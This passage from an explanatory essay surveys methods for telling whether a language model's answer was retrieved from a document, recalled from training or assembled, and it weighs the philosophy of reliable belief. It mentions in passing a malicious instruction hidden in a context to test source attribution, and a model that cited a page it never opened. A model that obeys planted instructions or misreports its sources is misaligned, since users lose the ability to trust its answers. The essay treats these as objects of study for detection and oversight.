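The popularity result in the last row of the table weakens the case for hidden states. Popularity is the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, which anyone can look up without access to the model. Using it to identify unassociated hallucinations in the Llama model gave an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the best probe. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated hallucinations, compared with 34% among the most popular. A probe could therefore be detecting, in large part, that the question is about someone obscure.

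*Masked by Consensus* (2026) provides a way to test this. It treats a hidden state as a combination of two parts:

hidden state ≈ public information + private information

The public part describes the question, such as its subject area, and any model that reads the question could represent it. The private part is specific to the model, such as whether its attempt to recall the fact succeeded. To separate them, the method trains a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether a different model will answer correctly. If this probe does as well as one trained on the second model's own hidden states, the probe on the second model has found nothing private. The same comparison would be useful for probes that predict an answer's origin.

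There is evidence that models have an internal signal for familiar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for it with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that break a hidden state down into a few active components from a large learned dictionary. Some components were active for people or things the model could recall facts about, and others for unfamiliar ones. Strengthening these components could make a chat model refuse to answer questions about a familiar name, or invent details about an unknown one it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

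The components also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a subject to the last token, so they affect a step in recall itself. But a model can recognise a name without having the particular fact it's asked for. It can recognise Obama and still give the wrong birthplace, and recognition might even make that error more likely by preventing a refusal. It can also recognise a name while copying the answer from a document.

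### When context and memory compete

A model uses its memory less when it is given a document. Wadhwa and colleagues blocked attention to show that Llama-2 and Phi-2 relied mainly on a supplied document, as described in the first section. They also used *causal tracing*, which involves scrambling part of the prompt, restoring one internal calculation at a time, and measuring how much of the answer's probability returns. In Llama-2, restoring the MLP calculations at the end of the subject's name raised the answer's probability by 0.2 without a document but by only about 0.04 with one.

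The comparison isn't quite fair because, in the runs with a document, Wadhwa and colleagues scrambled both the document and the subject, so restoring the subject alone reversed only part of the scrambling. The results from blocking attention don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), even an irrelevant passage suppresses recall. A model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight* might fail to do so when given a passage about medieval poetry. The paper cites experiments from 2024 in which six models did not use the answer they had learned in more than 60% of such cases.

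Other results suggest a smaller effect. In *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), adding an unrelated document to trivia questions lowered the accuracy of six models by 2 to 15 percentage points. Llama 3's accuracy, for example, fell from 71% to 58%. How often an irrelevant passage suppresses recall therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the set-up.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two mechanisms from Sun and colleagues (2025) that could explain why a model ignores a relevant document. Attention heads that copy from the context can lose the information they have found, and MLPs can overwrite it with stored knowledge. Neither mechanism explains why an irrelevant document would interfere with recall.

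Liu and colleagues tried to measure the balance between the two sources directly, using two scores that also come from Sun and colleagues:

reliance on context = external context score − λ × parametric knowledge score

The *external context score* is the cosine similarity between the answer's final hidden state and the parts of the context that receive the most attention. The *parametric knowledge score* measures how much the MLPs change the model's prediction for the next token. The constant λ puts the two scores on the same scale.

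The combined score was higher with a correct document than with an unrelated one for 84% of questions, averaged over four models, as expected if it measures context use. It was also higher with a correct document than with a false one for 79% of questions, which is harder to interpret. Models often follow false documents, and Llama 3's accuracy fell to 36% with one. If the score measured only reliance on context, it should be as high for a false document that the model followed as for a true one. The difference may be partly because the model sometimes ignored the false document, but the score probably also depends on whether the document disagrees with the model's memory.

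The parametric knowledge score has a similar problem. It predicted whether answers to open trivia questions were correct with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.77, but reached only 0.54 to 0.56 on multiple-choice questions. Since MLPs do more than supply stored facts, a large change they make to the prediction doesn't necessarily mean the model recalled something.

Brink and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that information from the context and from memory passes through largely separate attention circuits, and that both signals remain side by side in the hidden states. This helps explain why the balance between them is hard to measure, since a probe could detect a strong memory signal even when the model took its answer from the document.

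### Decoding a signal and proving its use

A successful probe shows that hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. To show that, researchers have to change the hidden states and see whether the answer changes. Brink and colleagues did not do this, so AttriWiki is evidence only that the source can be decoded from hidden states. The steering experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, which changed both source reports and many answers, come closer to showing that models use information about the source.

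*From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for questions about which continent a country is in. It first identifies the part of the hidden state that distinguishes Africa, Asia and Europe, then looks for other directions that might help produce the answer. One comes from prompts with invented labels, such as "Kenya = dax" and "China = fep", where the model must select the right item without using geography. Deleting such a direction shows whether it contributes to the answer beyond the model's knowledge of the continent.

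When deleting a direction changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret. The direction may be irrelevant, or the model may have another way to reach the answer, as Hochman and colleagues found for most of the facts they studied.

Probes also need to be compared with the visible text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that when models write their own answers, ten simple features of the text predict correctness at least as well as probes on hidden states. Rough rules for marking answers as correct can also create an apparent internal signal that still appears in new data. PARALLAX raised a similar doubt about hallucination detectors. Both studies concern correctness, but a probe for origin could mislead in the same way, for example by detecting how famous a name is, since recalled names tend to be famous.

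The paper avoids this problem with a task in which the text contains no clues. An ant makes a series of moves on a grid, and the model reads a statement of where the ant ends up. The false statements use the correct end points of other paths, so a classifier that saw only the statement scored 0.50, no better than chance. The probe scored 0.70 on short paths, compared with 0.59 for a measure based on the model's own output, but only 0.58 on long paths, which the model couldn't follow without writing out steps.

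The result for short paths concerns an assembled answer, unlike most of the evidence in this section. The model had partly calculated the ant's position, and its hidden states contained more of the result than its output did. The probe was still wrong fairly often, even on such a simple task.

### Larger models and longer answers

Most of these experiments used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and answers of a few words. Brink and colleagues say their probe works poorly on text without a clear name to examine. In a long answer, where the origin can change from one sentence to the next, someone would first have to decide which words to test and how to combine the results.

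Every model also needs its own probe. Adding a model to AttriWiki cost $2.33 in fees for GPT-4o mini and took at most about ten hours on one graphics processor. Training the probe took less than a minute, and running it adds almost no computation to an answer. But if a developer retrains the model, the probe may stop working, and some unknown names may have become known. Outsiders can't build a probe for a commercial model whose hidden states they can't access.

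### Translating hidden states into words

Developers can examine their own models, and they don't have to decide in advance which property to look for. Tools such as sparse autoencoders already reveal a great deal, but Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that their output still needs expert interpretation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. It uses two copies of the model:

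1. The *verbalizer* receives a hidden state and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state.
3. Training rewards descriptions that allow a more accurate reconstruction.

The measure of success is the share of the variation in hidden states that the reconstruction captures:

variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

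The finished systems reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8. This measure does not require a description to be true or even readable. The researchers encourage readable text by first training both copies on summaries and by penalising descriptions that drift too far from normal language.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, the description of its hidden state at the end of the first mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference to Claude's own. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the edit worked only about half the time. This shows that the description had captured a plan that affected the poem.

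The descriptions can also contain invented details. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might include a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims are more likely to be true when they recur over several neighbouring tokens. So a description of Claude as recalling a date or reading it from a document would need checking in much the same way as Claude's own source report.

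A related tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the concepts that a model represents at its middle layers. It does this by averaging, over many texts, how small changes to a hidden state would affect later calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards unreliable parts of this average and filters out spurious words. In their tests, it was better at revealing the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary.

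Such a tool could help identify assembled answers. If a model answered Rick's hunting problem with a bare "73" and the lens showed 12 cougars and 36 wolves in the middle layers, that would be evidence of calculation, but not proof, because the small models that Du and colleagues trained worked out a sum and then replaced it with a memorised answer.

Interest in these tools is growing partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to working on methods that can support safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey says less informative written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve,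 evaluate and deploy methods that monitor hidden states directly.

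## Which tests can establish the origin of an answer?

Few people can read a model's hidden states, but anyone who can use a model can run it again under different conditions. The tester still has to infer from these reruns what happened in the original run. Records of the original run and searches of the training data avoid this problem, but they require access that most users don't have.

### Asking again

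The easiest test is to ask the same question several times, each time in a fresh session, because within one session the model can copy its earlier answer from the context. Asking "are you sure?" has the same problem, and it can also prompt the model to apologize and change its answer, as Claude did with the two circles.

If repeated answers to the same question differ, as with DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai, the model probably has neither a firm memory nor a clear document to rely on. If the answers agree, how strongly that counts against guessing depends on how the model's guesses are spread. A model that picked at random from 20 equally likely years would give the same year three times in only one of 400 tests. But a model that put 70% of its probability on one plausible year would do so at least 34% of the time, even if it had never learned the date.

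### One date in three runs

A user who controls the document can learn more. Suppose someone uploads an article about the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland, and asks when it opened. The article gives the year as 1890, and so does the model. This is the *open-book* run. The user then tries two more runs in fresh sessions, with web search switched off:

- In the *closed-book* run, the model gets the question without the article.
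- In the *edited-book* run, the model gets a copy of the article in which every "1890" has become "1893".

The edited-book run is a home version of the counterfactual value substitution that Abbas and colleagues used on citations. A change of three years is better than a change of a century, because their models resisted large changes more often. The two extra runs can combine in eight ways:

| Edited-book answer | Closed-book answer: 1890 | Closed-book answer: another year, or "I don't know" |
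|---|---|---|
| 1893 | The model follows the article over its memory. It probably read "1890" there too, but may have recalled it. | The model almost certainly took "1890" from the article. |
| 1890 | The model trusts its memory over the article. It probably recalled "1890", unless the edit made it distrust the article. | The article may still contain a clue to 1890, or may have helped the model remember. |
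| Both years, with an objection | The model knows the date and noticed the conflict. It could have read or recalled "1890". | The article may contradict itself, or may have helped the model remember. |
| A third year | The edit confused the model, so the test needs repeating. | The model may be guessing or misreading the article. |

The evidence that a date came from the article is clearest when the model can't give the date without the article and changes its answer when the article changes. For a famous date, the user is more likely to find that the model can give the date without the article but still changes its answer when the article changes. That leaves some doubt about the source of the original answer, because a model can follow the article when it contradicts memory and still rely on memory when the two agree.

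When a model gives 1890 only with the edited article, the user can check whether the edit missed a mention of that year, such as in a title or picture caption. The article might also say that building began in 1882 and took about eight years. The model could then have worked out "1890" from those retrieved facts, which would make it an assembled answer. The same clue could lead a model that doesn't know the date to object to "1893".

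The open-book run can also produce a wrong answer. If the model gives 1882 with the original article but 1890 without it, it probably confused the start of building with the opening. If it gives 1882 in both runs, it may be recalling a wrong date. Changing 1882 in the article would help to distinguish a misreading from a recall error. Answers can vary by chance, so each run is worth repeating a few times.

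### Semantic entropy and token probabilities

Researchers turn repeated questioning into a number called *semantic entropy*, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the calculation:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. An entailment model puts two answers in the same group if each follows from the other, so "It opened in 1890" and "The opening was in 1890" count as one answer.
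3. The share of answers in each group gives the entropy:

semantic entropy = −sum over all groups of (share × log of share)

If eight of ten answers give 1890 and two give 1889, the entropy is 0.50 with natural logarithms. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of answers converts this to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is 0 when all ten answers have the same meaning and 1 when each gives a different year.

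This version needs only the text of the answers, so a patient user could calculate it by hand. The version in *OpenHalDet* (2026) also uses the probability the model gave each answer, which many commercial services don't reveal.

High entropy is evidence of a guess, but low entropy is much harder to interpret because a model can be equally consistent when it copies a date, recalls it or calculates it. *HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign of factual grounding, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer. For example, the builders finished the Forth Bridge in 1889, so a model might have wrongly learned that year as the opening date and repeat it ten times out of ten. Atmakuru and Goyal's models could also consistently repeat the false claims they memorised during training.

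Token probabilities are more useful when the tester compares a run that includes the article with one that doesn't. If a model gives "1890" a probability of 99% with the article and 5% without it, the article made the answer likely. If the probability without the article is already 90%, the article can raise it only slightly, whether or not the model read the date there. The comparison can therefore show how much the model needed the article to give that answer, but a small difference doesn't show that the model ignored the article.

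### Removing passages from the context

When the context contains many passages, a tester can find out which ones matter by removing some and checking the effect. This is called *context ablation*. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method that removes random selections of sentences, usually 32 times. After each removal, it records the probability *p* that the model still gives its original answer. It then finds the scores that best fit this formula:

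log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = constant + sum of the scores of the sentences still present

A sentence with a high score makes the answer more likely. The logarithm keeps the formula's predicted probabilities between 0 and 1.

This example uses invented numbers and scores whole passages instead of sentences. Passage A gives the opening year of the Forth Bridge, B describes its steel and C describes its paint. The model gives "1890" a probability of 95% when A is present and 10% when it isn't, and B and C make no difference. Adding A raises the left side of the formula from −2.2 to 2.9, so A scores 5.1 and the others score 0.

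Now suppose that C also gives the opening year:

| Passages present (with or without B) | Probability of "1890" if only A gives the year | Probability of "1890" if A and C both give it |
|---|---|---|
| A and C | 95% | 95% |
| A only | 95% | 95% |
| C only | 10% | 95% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

When passages A and C both give the year, removing only one changes nothing, because the model can get the year from the other. Removing one passage at a time would therefore give the false result that neither matters. Removing passages at random works better because it sometimes removes both. If every combination occurs equally often, an ordinary fit gives A and C a score of about 2.6 each.

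But the formula describes the situation badly. It predicts that removing A alone would lower the probability from about 99% to 84%, when it stays at 95%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources repeat the same information. They suggest checking the formula against removals that were not used to fit it.

In their tests on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, the method matched or beat several alternatives, including attention weights and similarity of meaning. It needs few removals because most statements depend on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When the researchers hid a malicious instruction in the context, the method ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

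A passage can still get a low score when it supports the answer, because a model that learned the fact in training may give the same answer without the passage. The method can also miss indirect dependence. Suppose a model takes someone's year of birth from a document and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on the document, but the model can calculate it from the previous sentence, so removing the document may barely affect it.

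### Documents about invented facts

A model can't recall a fact that someone has just made up. *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024) used this to separate reading from memory. It contains 17,954 documents in which writers invented people, places and events, such as a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University", and 89,770 questions, about a fifth of which have no answer in the text. Barring a lucky guess, a model that correctly answers a specific question about one of these events must have used the document.

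All 18 models that Monteiro and colleagues tested scored lower on these questions than on TriviaQA, whose documents came from Wikipedia, and Command R+'s score fell by half. When the researchers removed the TriviaQA documents, the scores of the models they retested hardly fell. They conclude that models tend to rely more on memory than on the documents they are given. The results show that a good TriviaQA score is poor evidence that a model read the documents. But the two sets also differ in their documents and questions, which could explain part of the gap in scores.

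The guarantee also ends once the documents are published, because newer models may have learned them in training. Monteiro and colleagues planned to publish the last of them in June 2025. A user can get around this by writing a new document about, say, a fictional bridge that opened in 1893. If the chatbot gives that year, it can read the documents it receives. That doesn't prove it read the date of the Forth Bridge in a document, because it could have recalled that date but had no memory of the fictional bridge.

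### The operator's records

The company running a chatbot can check what happened in the original run. A *tool-call log* records the model's requests to tools and the results, and a *retrieval log* records the passages that the search component fetched. These logs can show that a search never took place, or that a model cited a page without opening it, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the PayPal example.

A log can show that a passage reached the model, but not that the model used it. If the passage says the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, the model could still have recalled the date. The log is better at ruling retrieval out. If no passage, earlier message or other part of the context contained "1890", the model must have recalled the year or worked it out. The log also rules out as a source any passage that arrived after the model had written the answer.

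This reasoning works only if the log is complete. With a record of the exact context, model version and settings, the operator can repeat the run with a passage removed or edited. A list of web addresses isn't enough, because the pages may have changed and the model may have received only short extracts.

### Searching the training data

For a recalled answer, the next step is to look for its source in the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For the largest model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer because the developers sorted the data in advance, like the entries in a dictionary.

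The tool finds the longest stretches of an answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the conversation. In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the tool found the same words in the training data.

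Such a match shows that the model could have learned the words from that document. But the model may have learned the fact from other documents that state it differently, or put together common words that happen to match. In another example, a line of arithmetic ending in "= 210" appeared word for word in the training data, but the model could still have calculated it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it.

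Matching an answer's text to documents can be misleading. When the software developer Simon Willison asked an Olmo 3 model for a short biography of himself, it wrongly said that he had co-founded a company and worked at Anthropic (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). The matching tool linked the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about someone else, and none of the documents it highlighted looked relevant.

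Even rare phrases are weak evidence of an answer's origin. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes a study of top-selling self-published books on Amazon. Rare expressions from earlier books covered 43.2% of the text in books with substantial detected AI writing, but also 37.6% in books with none.

A missing match doesn't rule out copying either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupted the match. In passages longer than 15 tokens, the remaining fragments matched many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

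### Estimating influence

*Influence functions* address the question of cause more directly. They estimate how a model's output would change if a particular document had not been in its training data. Retraining a large model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so researchers use an approximation:

influence ≈ answer's gradient × correction × document's gradient

A text's *gradient* describes the small changes to the model's weights that would make the text more probable. If the gradients of the document and the answer point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. A correction to this comparison accounts for how changes in different weights interact, but researchers can only approximate it for large models.

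The training documents that most influence an answer often don't state the fact it gives. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) estimated influence for a model with 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens of training data. Its method was best at finding examples that affected the model's predictions, but ordinary text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Some influential examples only made the model more likely to predict certain names or kinds of relation. The influential examples and the passages stating the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more data.

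Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this by retraining small models. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on a version of it without the sentences that linked the two parts of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France". They also removed sentences that mentioned just one of the two, if that name was fairly rare. They examined the facts that only the first model had learned.

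Of the ten most influential sentences for each of these facts, 66% mentioned only one of the two names and 19% mentioned both. Many mentions of Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer even if they don't say which country it is in. About 22% of the sentences were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", and Sindlinger and colleagues think their scaling of the scores gave very short texts too much weight.

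The first model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia covered well, but the retrained model failed on only 261 of these. It could apparently work out many of the others from related facts or from which answers are common, although the filter may also have missed some sentences. An answer that looks recalled may therefore have no single source document.

The evidence on how well influence estimates work is mixed:

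- *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly on a range of tasks.
- In *DATE-LM* (2025), they beat text search at finding the source of a fact when the researchers altered the training examples so that shared words no longer gave the source away.
- Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, found that scores for single documents in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were too noisy to show which kinds of text supported which abilities. Combining the scores by topic and format gave clearer patterns, and making the model unlearn high-scoring topics partly confirmed them.

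For now, influence estimates are more reliable for broad questions about training data than for naming the document behind one answer.

### Which models these tools cover

OLMoTrace covered three OLMo models when it came out in 2025, and Ai2 added Olmo 3 that November. In principle, the method works for any model if the operator has all its training data. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* reports that Stanford's Marin and Swiss AI's Apertus also have public training data, so outsiders could build a similar search for them. For closed models, only the developers could run such a search.

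In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with copies saved throughout training. Researchers can continue training from any copy, so they could add a document at a chosen point and measure its effect directly. The results might not apply to much larger models.

### What a user of a closed model can find out

A user of a closed model can test whether it gives the same answer each time, whether it can answer without a document, and whether its answer follows changes made to the document. With API access, the user can often also keep the model version fixed and control more of the context. These tests can show that one origin is much more likely than another, especially when the model clearly can't answer without the document.

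Users usually can't see the full context of the run that produced an answer, which may include hidden instructions, notes from earlier chats and search extracts. They also can't search the training data or examine the model's hidden states. If the model learned a fact in training and a document in its context also states it, no test in a chat window can establish which source the model used.

Some users can't change the documents available to a chatbot. The Air Canada customer could have asked the chatbot again about bereavement fares, but could not have edited the airline's policy page or removed it from the context. Only the airline or its software supplier could have checked what the chatbot retrieved and rerun the question without that material.

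## What does knowing the origin add to knowing that an answer is correct?

Finding out where an answer came from can take reruns, logs and access to a model's internal states, so a reader may reasonably ask whether it is worth the effort. Someone who asks when the Forth Bridge opened and is correctly told 1890 has what they asked for.

### Right and wrong answers from each origin

Every origin can produce both correct and incorrect answers:

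| Origin | Correct answer | Incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | The article gives 1890, and the model copies it. | The article has a misprint, 1896, and the model copies it faithfully. |
| Recalled | The model learned 1890 in training and repeats it. | The model learned 1889, the year the builders finished, and repeats that. |
| Assembled by inference | The model knows that building began in 1882 and took eight years, and adds the two numbers. | The model makes a slip in the addition and gets 1891. |
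| Assembled by guessing | The model picks 1890 as a likely year for a Victorian railway bridge. | The model picks 1875 for the same reason. |

The four correct answers are equally useful to someone who only needs the year. The misprint is an awkward case because the model read the article correctly and still gave a wrong answer.

Each origin has its own typical failures. A retrieved document can contain an error, be out of date or concern something else, and the model can misread a good one, for example by giving 1882 as the opening year. A recalled fact can also be out of date, so a model trained before March 2026 may still name Alex Chriss as PayPal's CEO. When recalling, the model can also confuse things that often appear together, such as Barack Obama and Chicago. An inference can contain a mistake, like the 3 × 3 in the problem about Rick's hunting trip, or start from a false premise.

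When an answer is wrong, knowing its origin helps people fix it. If the model copied a misprint from an article, someone has to correct the article, because a better model would copy the misprint too. If the model recalled an outdated fact, a current document may help, and if it made an arithmetic error, a calculator will. A correct answer needs no repair, so it is less obvious what knowing its origin adds.

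### Reliable processes

Philosophers have long asked a similar question about people, namely whether a true belief is any better for having been formed in a good way. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) gave an influential account of what counts as a good way, called *process reliabilism*, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs. His examples of reliable processes include perception, memory and good reasoning, while his examples of unreliable ones include wishful thinking, hasty generalisation and guesswork.

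Whether a belief is justified depends on its history. Goldman describes a man, Nelson, who believes a complicated mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. His belief can't be false, since mathematical truths hold necessarily, but it isn't justified.

Goldman recognised that good reasoning produces false conclusions from false premises, and that a good memory preserves false beliefs as well as true ones. He therefore requires only *conditional reliability* from reasoning and memory, meaning that their results are mostly true when their inputs are true. The resulting belief is justified only if the inputs are justified too. Copying a date from an article is also conditionally reliable, so a reader who knows that a model copied accurately still needs to know whether the article was trustworthy.

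The account also says that a belief with several causes is justified if at least one of its histories is reliable throughout. Suppose a model both read "1890" in a good article and remembered it, and nobody can separate the two contributions. By this standard, we wouldn't need to separate them.

Goldman's theory is about beliefs. Philosophers dispute whether models have any, but a reader who accepts "1890" forms one. Goldman, with some hesitation, counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the process that forms a belief. The relevant process would then be something like accepting what the chatbot wrote. How the model produced the answer would still matter, because it affects how often accepting what the chatbot wrote gives the reader a true belief.

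### Right by luck

A guess that happens to be correct is the simplest case of *epistemic luck*, in which someone has a true belief only by chance. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a belief can be true by luck even when the person has good reasons for it. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job, and has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith will get the job, and also happens to have ten coins. The conclusion is true and Smith has good reasons for it, but doesn't know it.

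The same can happen to an AI answer. Suppose a user asks when a chemist called Anna Schmidt was born. The model retrieves an accurate page about a different Anna Schmidt, who was born in the same year, and copies the year. The answer is correct and came from a reliable document. If the user changed the year on the page, the answer would change too, so a counterfactual edit would confirm that the model had retrieved it.

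The model would probably get the next question wrong. If the user asked where Schmidt studied, it would give the other woman's university. So knowing that an answer was retrieved doesn't rule out that it was correct by luck, because the page may be about the wrong person.

### Which process counts?

Reliability is a rate of success, so it is a property of a type of process, not of a single event. But every event belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) gives the example of Smith, who looks out of a window and recognises a maple tree. This is a case of seeing something, of identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window). These types have very different success rates, and a reliabilist needs to specify which of them determines whether Smith's belief is justified.

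Goldman had already noticed this *generality problem*. A type defined so narrowly that it covers only one event has a reliability of either 100% or zero. Conee and Feldman argue that a solution must follow a general principle, give plausible verdicts and depend on reliability itself, not another standard under that name. They consider the prospects for one "worse than bleak".

The problem is easy to reproduce with a language model. When a model recalls that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, the process could be any of these:

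- answering a question;
- answering a history question from memory;
- recalling the opening year of a famous bridge;
- answering this exact question with this version of the model and this prompt.

A model's success rate varies even among school mathematics problems. In tests by Li and colleagues, OLMo 2 did far worse when the problems had more difficult numbers.

The three origins are also broad types, and reliability can vary within each. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance is enough to know that there is a tree in the garden, but not how many leaves it has. Similarly, a model's memory may be excellent for capital cities and poor for the birthdays of minor politicians. Learning that a model recalled an answer is much more informative if you also know how well it recalls facts of that kind.

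Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, applies the generality problem to people who form beliefs from the output of an AI system. Such a system is often reliable over a substantial range of inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs. Buijsman argues that, under existing solutions to the generality problem, describing the process more narrowly can't resolve this, and proposes measuring reliability over a restricted range instead.

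A reader can use the narrowest type for which someone has enough test results. But narrower types have fewer results, so their success rates are less certain. If a model got 19 of 20 questions about bridges right, its observed success rate is 95%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

### A good cup of coffee

Suppose a reader knows that an answer is correct and that it came from a reliable process. Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*, argues that reliability cannot make a true belief more valuable, just as a good espresso doesn't taste better because a reliable machine made it. We value reliability in an espresso machine because we value espresso, but we don't value it in a dripping tap because we don't want the drips.

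Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, set out the resulting argument against reliabilism in three steps:

1. Knowledge is true belief that a reliable process produced.
2. If a belief is already true, its reliable production doesn't make it more valuable.
3. Knowledge is therefore no more valuable than a true belief that came from an unreliable process.

Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of truth seems to swamp the value of reliability. Most people who find the conclusion unacceptable reject the first step. Zagzebski and Pritchard, in *Veritism and epistemic value*, argue that the problem isn't limited to reliabilism.

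Zagzebski's solution is to treat a belief as more like a person's act than a machine's product. An act can be better because of its motive, and a person who reaches the truth through a love of truth deserves credit for it. This solution doesn't seem to work for an AI answer considered on its own, because the answer is a machine's product. The coffee comparison therefore fits a chatbot's text better than human belief, although a reader who carefully checks the text could still deserve credit for the belief they form.

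Goldman and Olsson accept that origin sometimes adds nothing to a true belief. To count how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, we count everyone who has the information, even those who got it from someone they knew to be untrustworthy. In this weak sense, knowledge is just true belief. In replying to the swamping problem, Goldman and Olsson use a stronger sense of knowledge and consider the beliefs a person will form later.

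Their main example is a driver on the way to Larissa who comes to two forks in the road. The car's navigation system gives the correct direction at the first fork. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too. If it was right by luck, the driver may well get lost. The driver has the same true belief at the first fork in both cases, but is more likely to reach Larissa with the reliable system. Similarly, a reliable espresso machine doesn't improve today's cup, but it makes a good cup tomorrow more likely.

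*In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson, 2009) calls this extra value *indicator value*. A good medical test result is good news because it indicates that the patient is healthy, even though it doesn't make the patient healthy.

### Two routes to an answer

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a chatbot always uses the same method for questions of a certain kind. It either looks up the answers in a good reference work and is right 95% of the time, or relies on a patchy memory and is right 40% of the time. For a reader who considers both methods equally likely, the chance that an answer is correct is 67.5%, the average of the two rates.

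The reader now checks one answer and finds that it is correct. By Bayes' rule:

chance of the better route = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 70%

chance that the next answer is correct = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 79%

The same calculation works for other things the reader might learn:

| What the reader knows | Chance of the better route | Chance that the next answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
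| Nothing yet | 50% | 67.5% |
| One answer was correct | 70% | 79% |
| Three answers out of three were correct | 93% | 91% |
| Five answers out of five were correct | 99% | 94% |
| One answer was wrong | 8% | 44% |
| The chatbot uses the better route | 100% | 95% |

Once the reader has checked an answer, knowing its route adds nothing, as the swamping objection holds. But it raises the probability that the next answer will be correct from 79% to 95%. The gain depends on how much the routes differ in accuracy. If the weaker route were right 90% of the time, the gain would be only about two percentage points.

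Knowing the route can also keep a reader from overreacting to a mistake. After one wrong answer, a reader who doesn't know the route should expect the next answer to be right only 44% of the time, while one who knows that the chatbot used the better route should still expect 95%.

Olsson discusses the objection that if a reliable route is valuable because it makes later true beliefs likely, a false belief from that route might seem just as valuable as a true one. He replies that a true belief also has value of its own, which a false belief lacks. He adds that a mistake may make a person less likely to use a good method again.

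### What the calculation assumes

Goldman and Olsson's reply depends on four conditions, which they think usually hold:

- similar questions come up again;
- the method is still available when they do;
- the person uses it again;
- it remains reliable for these questions.

With a chatbot, the third condition is the most doubtful. A user may ask two similar questions without knowing that the system searched the web for one and answered the other from memory. An update to the model can also change how reliable either method is.

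Olsson discusses a related objection by the philosopher Joachim Horvath, who points out that people have many reliable and unreliable ways of forming beliefs. If someone with good eyesight gets one true belief from an unreliable informant, they can still use their eyesight for the next question. So one lucky belief may be weak evidence about the beliefs that follow.

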